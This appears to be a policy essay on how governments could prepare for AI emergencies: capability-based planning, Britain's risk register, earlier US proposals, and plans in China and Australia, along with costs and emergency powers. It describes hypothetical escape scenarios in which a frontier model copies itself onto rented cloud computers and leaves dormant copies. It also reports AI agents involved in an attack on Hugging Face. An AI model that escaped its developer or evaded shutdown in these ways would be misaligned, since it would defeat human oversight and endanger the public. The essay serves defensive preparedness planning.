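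A hospital that switches to a second AI supplier gets less protection than cryptographers get from switching to a method that relies on different mathematics. Frontier AI developers all train their models in broadly similar ways, so if a fault comes from the training, the second supplier's model may have it too.

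## What a preparation programme would contain

A government can find out how ready it is without predicting what will go wrong. Mengesha and colleagues consider a hypothetical case in which a frontier model copies itself out of the company developing it and starts running on rented cloud computers. They ask who would notice, which agency would be responsible for responding, whom that agency should consult, and what law would let it shut the model down.

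The cloud provider might notice nothing, because it would see a customer who pays the bills. The developer has a better chance of noticing if it watches its own network, although OpenAI took a week to recognise its agents in the attack on Hugging Face. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes that cloud companies and the authorities watch together for signs of a model replicating itself.

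It is also unclear who would be responsible for handling an AI crisis. In the United States, the FBI investigates intrusions, CISA helps the victims, and the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation know most about the models. Britain assigns each kind of emergency to a lead department, usually the one that handles the subject day to day. For AI that would probably be the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). But Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out what an AI crisis would require of all departments together.

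Whoever took charge would need to consult the developer, which knows how the model behaves, and the provider, which can find the machines. If the machines were abroad, another government would have to take part too.

The first shutdown might not need a special law, because cloud contracts usually let the provider suspend a customer who breaks its rules. A government would need legal power if the provider refused, or if stopping the model meant shutting down a computer that also held hospital records. The American order against Claude Fable 5 is a poor precedent because it told a company who could use its product, whereas in this case the company has already lost control of the product.

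The model could keep copying itself while institutions settle these questions. If the number of copies doubled every six hours (an invented rate), one copy would become 2⁸, or 256, after two days of looking for the right official, possibly in several countries.

### Planning for abilities instead of events

Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. Likelihoods are especially hard to estimate for AI, so in August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues proposed capability-based planning, which defence and emergency planners already use. This method starts from what a government must be able to do in a wide range of crises, whatever their likelihood.

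The planners chose four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class they picked three features with two possible values. The features for cyberattacks are whether anyone intends the harm, whether a few people or many have the AI, and whether the AI acts alone or needs a person's approval. This gives eight combinations per class, and the planners look for a scenario to fit each one, which prevents them from writing eight versions of the attack they fear most. When several scenarios fit a combination, they keep the most severe, so the collection is skewed towards severe outcomes.

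The next step is to list capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target, such as "contain computing power" or "contain deployed models". The full list has 65.

Raters then take each capability and scenario together and answer three yes-or-no questions:

1. Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
2. Could a competent government improvise it in time?
3. Would the response fail without it?

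They also score, from one to three, how much the capability would help and how much harm using it would do. In the rented-computer case, the government clearly needs a way to cut off the model's computing power. It probably could not improvise one if nobody had the legal authority or the provider's emergency number, and without one the response would probably fail. Cutting off the computers would help a great deal, so the capability might score three for help. It might score one for harm if the provider suspended a single account, but three if the provider had to close a data centre that hospitals relied on.

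Finally, the government chooses a decision rule for turning the ratings into priorities. A capability ranks higher if it satisfies the rule in a larger share of the scenarios.

| Decision rule | What a capability must do to count in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Meet a need and help at least partly, without severe harm |
| Decisive only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe harm |
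| Do no harm | Help at least partly, at no cost beyond money and effort |
| No substitute | Help at least partly, where the response would fail without it |
| Worst case | The same as "no substitute", but only in scenarios that threaten human survival |

The same ratings work with every rule, so a new minister with a different attitude to risk could change the rule without redoing the ratings. The "no-regret" label is generous, though, because the rule allows moderate harm to other people. A business that lost its computers for a week because of a false alarm might well regret the decision.

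### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tested the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each. The table shows the share of the scenario and capability pairs they considered in each class where the scenario needed the capability and a government could not improvise it in time.

| Class of threat | Needed but impossible to improvise |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 62% |
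| Concentration of power | 57% |
| AI-assisted biological attacks | 38% |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | 36% |

Existing bodies can do part of the work in a biological or cyber crisis. Public health agencies trace outbreaks whether or not AI helped to design the germ, and security agencies deal with hackers every day. But no comparable institution has experience recapturing an AI model.

In the most demanding loss-of-control scenario, 12 of the 13 capabilities were essential. If each had a 95% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 worked would be 54% (0.95¹²). But a government that shut down the model in three countries and failed in a fourth would still have limited the damage. A yes-or-no rating doesn't count such partial success, so Mengesha and colleagues go too far in concluding that a government with some of the capabilities "may effectively hold nothing".

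The highest priorities under most rules were mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries. If a fuller study confirmed this, ministers could start on both before agreeing how much risk to accept. The exception was the "decisive only" rule, which mobilising institutions met in only 4% of scenarios and containing deployed models met in 32%. Good coordination helps in almost every scenario, but a programme would also need the means to shut down the computers running these models.

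The team rightly calls these numbers illustrative and the ranking tentative, because the same few people wrote the scenarios and rated the capabilities, and no government has yet tried most of those capabilities. A full study of 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios would have 1,820 pairs, and with five answers per pair, each rater would make 9,100 judgements. The team experimented with AI models as raters but wants to check them against experts before relying on them. For now, the pilot is better evidence that the method is workable than that its rankings are correct.

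### Why Britain's risk register leaves these events out

Britain has one of the more developed systems for assessing national risks. The National Risk Register, the public version of its classified National Security Risk Assessment, lists 87 risks in its 2026 edition. The public register does not list loss of control over an AI model as an emergency in its own right.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released the guidance for an earlier version of the assessment, and it helps explain why. To qualify, a risk generally needed a credible chance of happening within two years and evidence that its probability in the next year was at least 1 in 100,000. An attack could also qualify if there was credible evidence that someone had the intent and ability to carry it out and that Britain was vulnerable. Officials could leave out a risk if they had too little evidence to assess it.

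A short horizon excludes dangers that take a long time to prepare for. If a danger is six years away and preparation takes four, a two-year horizon brings it to officials' attention two years too late. The current method is better in this respect. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials now look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, and two years ahead for malicious threats because these change faster. Faster change is a good reason to update the forecast often, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to build laboratories or recruit staff.

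The likelihood floor is low enough that many AI risks might pass it. Even the lowest estimate from the forecasting tournaments, a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, comes to about 1 in 50,000 a year if spread over five years. The demand for evidence is harder to meet, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a probability, and officials may reasonably hesitate to treat a forecaster's opinion as a measurement. The rule can therefore exclude even a likely danger because its probability is unknown.

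The government has also classified AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, as climate change does. When an MP asked in February 2026 whether the next register would include loss of control, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis pointed to this classification, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Jarvis added that DSIT's own AI risk register did include loss-of-control scenarios. But the chronic-risk category suits slow changes in the job market much better than a model that escapes suddenly.

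Adding one sudden AI emergency to Britain's risk register would give a department the job of planning how to find a model that had caused harm and stop it from doing so again. The register already covers cyberattacks and failures of digital systems, which AI could cause, and officials reasonably prepare for consequences that many emergencies share. A hospital's generator, for example, works no matter what cut the power, but it doesn't help officials find the model responsible or prevent another power cut. The government is reviewing its method and intends to make changes from 2027, which is a good opportunity to add an AI emergency.

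### Three proposals and what became of them

Before the incidents of 2026, researchers had suggested much of what a programme would need. The earliest of three detailed proposals, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), divided the American government's task into detecting a threat, escalating it to someone senior and responding.

For detection, they wanted officials to interview researchers at the leading AI companies regularly, perhaps monthly, and inspectors to work inside the companies, as they do at nuclear power stations. A monthly interview might have revealed the warning signs that one OpenAI team saw about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but only if the official had spoken to that team. For escalation, they proposed a hotline staffed by people who would understand a report about AI. They feared that a junior official might hear of a danger and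 not know whom to tell, or that a senior official might not see why it mattered.

Their plan for the first 48 hours was to halt development of the dangerous model, secure its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and assemble experts. This is sensible when one company has the only copy. It would do little once thousands of people had downloaded the model, so they put heavy emphasis on prevention in that case. Their suggestion that the government would then probably take over advanced AI development is much more speculative, and a country could adopt the rest of the plan without it.

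Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) made a second proposal in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, published by the research organisation RAND in July 2025. They found no agreed definition of loss of control, no consensus on the warning signs and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They wanted governments and developers to settle these points together. They also wanted governments to track large computing resources and consider compulsory reporting, and developers to write rules for escalating an alarm and practise using them.

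CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025) proposed a preparation programme designed to appeal to an administration that dislikes regulation. It recommended three capacities: awareness of what AI can do, policies that can change quickly, and readiness to respond to incidents. The second is the most distinctive, because CNAS wanted officials to draft a plan for compulsory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary arrangements failed. It also wanted regular exercises with companies, a review after every serious incident, and discussions of emergency response with adversaries as well as allies.

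By December 2026, governments and companies had adopted parts of these plans.

| Measure | Main supporters | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports | Somani and colleagues | In force in California, with New York to follow in January |
| Protection for whistleblowers | All three groups | In force in California; CNAS wanted a federal law |
| Inspectors inside AI companies | Wasil and colleagues | Some outside evaluators, at companies' invitation |
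| Company rules for escalating alarms | Somani and colleagues | OpenAI is tightening its rules after the Hugging Face attack |
| A clear lead agency in Washington | Wasil and colleagues, CNAS | Several agencies still share the work |

Some progress has been reversed. President Biden's 2023 order, which Wasil and colleagues built on, required developers to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The voluntary review he created in 2026 restored some of the government's visibility into new models, but it gave the main decisions to the NSA, whereas CNAS had wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead on AI risks.

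Incident reporting has advanced the furthest. Zhang and colleagues note that California requires a report within 24 hours, instead of the usual 15 days, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. Legislators may have started with reporting because it is relatively cheap and requires little of the government. But as Mengesha and colleagues point out, reporting depends on someone at the other end being able to work out the cause, contain the damage and repair it. The official who receives a report needs to know how to reach those people at any hour.

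### China, Australia and Britain

China has gone furthest in including AI in its national emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Technical guidelines issued that September define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. They also set out four phases of work: preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, containing the harm and rebuilding.

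The plan is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues describe the measures for reducing catastrophic risk during development as underdeveloped, and most existing Chinese rules deal with content and ordinary security. Zhang and colleagues recommend requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to safeguards for each level of danger. Chinese companies have been reluctant to disclose their own preparations. A survey that Zhang and colleagues cite found that only three of 13 developers had published the results of their risk evaluations.

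Chinese officials acted quickly in early 2026, after companies and local governments rushed to adopt OpenClaw, an AI agent that anyone could download. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand its instructions and delete emails or important data, and regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. This was a fairly easy case because the government already controlled those organisations. Finding a copy of a model on a private company's computers would be harder.

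Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors want Australia to have its own AI crisis plan. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government said it would handle AI incidents within its existing crisis framework. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Grundy and Sadler object that officials would probably treat such incidents as cyberattacks, which the framework defines as events that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A chatbot could teach someone to make a biological weapon without affecting any of these, so the officials in charge would have the wrong instructions and might call the wrong experts.

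They are right about the chatbot, but a separate AI plan could create the opposite problem. If an escaped model attacked a power company, that would be both an AI incident and a cyberattack, and two teams with two plans could lose hours deciding which applies. Australia could avoid this by keeping one crisis centre and adding an AI annex with the contacts, legal powers and technical options the centre would need. Grundy and Sadler's proposal is compatible with this because their plan would feed into the existing coordination system. They also want Australia to check that its infrastructure law covers the companies that supply computing power for advanced AI, which would matter a great deal in the rented-computer case.

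Britain is the best equipped to test a plan, although its public register lists no AI emergency. In 2026 officials assessed all 23 of the government's emergency response capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated team challenged their conclusions. The UK Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reports that the government is now acting on the weaknesses this exposed, though the assessment is internal. The government has also held its largest pandemic exercise and trained more than 4,500 civil servants in crisis management since 2023. An AI exercise could use the same staff and methods.

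Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has argued for stronger defences. In September, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026) reported his view that testing models was "good but clearly insufficient". Narayan was most concerned about cyberattacks, but also worried about biochemical risks and models that go beyond their instructions. He thought it took a long chain of reasoning to get from these risks to human extinction. His position is evidence that a politician can doubt the most extreme warnings and still prepare. But the pilot suggests that existing institutions can already improvise most against cyberattacks, so a programme that followed only his priorities might neglect the larger gap in readiness elsewhere.

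### What it would cost

Much of the most useful work is cheap. Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting by choosing a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking the government's contacts with AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators. They expect both measures to need little new money. The rented-computer case would be much easier to handle if an official already had the cloud provider's emergency number and knew that someone would answer it.

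A permanent duty desk would cost more, but not much by government standards. Keeping two specialists on duty at all times takes 336 staff hours a week, or about ten people on 35-hour weeks. Twelve people would allow for some holidays and illness. At an assumed $250,000 each, including overheads, the desk would cost $3 million a year. Recruiting twelve suitable people could be harder than funding the desk, because AI companies and the agencies that test models also want to hire them.

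Some protective measures would be far more expensive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends strengthening food supplies, medicine production and electricity networks so that people could survive an emergency shutdown of infrastructure. A government could not justify much of this spending by AI risk alone unless it thought a catastrophe fairly likely. But spare transformers and medicine stocks are also useful after a storm or a war, so AI risk needs to justify only the spending beyond what those dangers already justify.

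Companies often warn that safety work will make a country less competitive. RAND argues in a separate paper that what matters is how much of AI's benefit remains after losses from accidents, misuse and wider disruption. This is a good argument for preparation that reduces those losses cheaply, but not for a long annual report that nobody reads.

### Emergency powers

A power to stop dangerous AI can also be used to punish a company or silence an opponent, and the American government's use of export controls in June 2026 illustrates the danger. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the controls required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models.

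Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies a 2018 law as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had regularly used such letters to restrict chip sales to particular buyers in China, but never to cut off every foreign national worldwide from a product. Because the letter to Anthropic was secret, other developers could not tell what to avoid. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk four months earlier, so some observers suspected that the government was singling the company out.

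The episode also showed that a shutdown can be fast when companies cooperate. Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud division to end access for "all users in all regions" on the day of the order, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. That worked because everyone involved knew where customers were using the models, but the same approach would not have found a copy running under a false name.

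Governments will probably use such powers again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, in a survey that closed shortly before the order, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If that is roughly right, refusing to write rules for emergency powers is unlikely to prevent their use, and would leave officials to stretch old laws written for other purposes.

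Rules for a narrow problem should be narrow. For the rented-computer case, a legislature could let one named official order a cloud company to suspend specified accounts for 72 hours if there was evidence that a model was running there without its developer's permission. A judge would have to approve any extension, and the government would have to publish the order once the danger had passed. This power could not have stopped Fable, whose developer had approved its release. It would also be too weak for a model that had spread across thousands of machines in many countries. A government that wanted broader powers could ask the legislature for them openly.

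A suspension may need extending even after the model has been stopped. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI system acting against people might leave dormant copies elsewhere, so lifting the restrictions before removing the threat could restart the crisis. This is a legitimate reason for a long emergency, but a dishonest leader would give the same reason, so the judge would need access to independent technical advice.

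For accidents, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher prefers automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading. They leave less room for political abuse because nobody decides whom to stop. But they can cause false alarms. If a breaker made one mistake every 1,000 days and a real emergency happened once every 30 years, there would be about 11 false shutdowns for every real one. An AI company could tolerate that on its test network, but a country could not on its electricity grid. The shutdowns at the top of Gruetzemacher's scale cut off power supplies and would themselves be catastrophic, so no machine should order one alone.

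Concentration of power is the hardest case for any government-run programme, because in some scenarios the threat may come from the government itself. Mengesha and colleagues' raters have to ask what a "good-faith government" would do with each capability. Good faith is a fair assumption in a pandemic, but it may not hold here. A president who could close any data centre in an emergency would have one more means of staying in power illegally. Courts, legislatures, state governments and officers who can refuse unlawful orders have to provide the defences against this, so a single lead agency would be the wrong design.

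### Planning for the wrong event

Britain's influenza plan shows that a government can prepare diligently for the wrong disease. Planning around capabilities reduces this danger, because a duty desk or a list of contacts is useful in many crises. But planners still have to imagine scenarios to decide which capabilities they need, so some of the danger remains.

Mengesha and colleagues compared their scenarios with five possible worlds for 2030 that the British government had described. Each scenario could happen in at least two of them, but most fit better with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. If progress is slow, a programme based on these scenarios would spend too much on containing powerful models and perhaps too little on addressing fraud or unreliable software. A planner could correct for this by adding slow-progress scenarios and checking which capabilities still rank highly.

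Plans also go out of date. The United States has kept using a list of emergency capabilities based on scenarios from the mid-2000s, long after the threats changed. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to review their scenarios at signposts agreed in advance, but they do not specify what should trigger new spending. One sensible signpost would be an independent evaluator finding that a model could copy itself to outside computers and keep running there. The government could decide now how many people it would hire and which powers it would request if that happened.

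Exercises are an inexpensive way to find out whether a plan relies too much on events going as expected. Officials could rehearse the rented-computer case and learn halfway through that the data centre is in a country with no agreement to help. In the next exercise, the model could be one that anyone may legally download, so that no developer can withdraw it and the customer running it has broken no rule. Staff would have to work out who could act and under what law, and they would send any question they could not answer to the lead department with a deadline.
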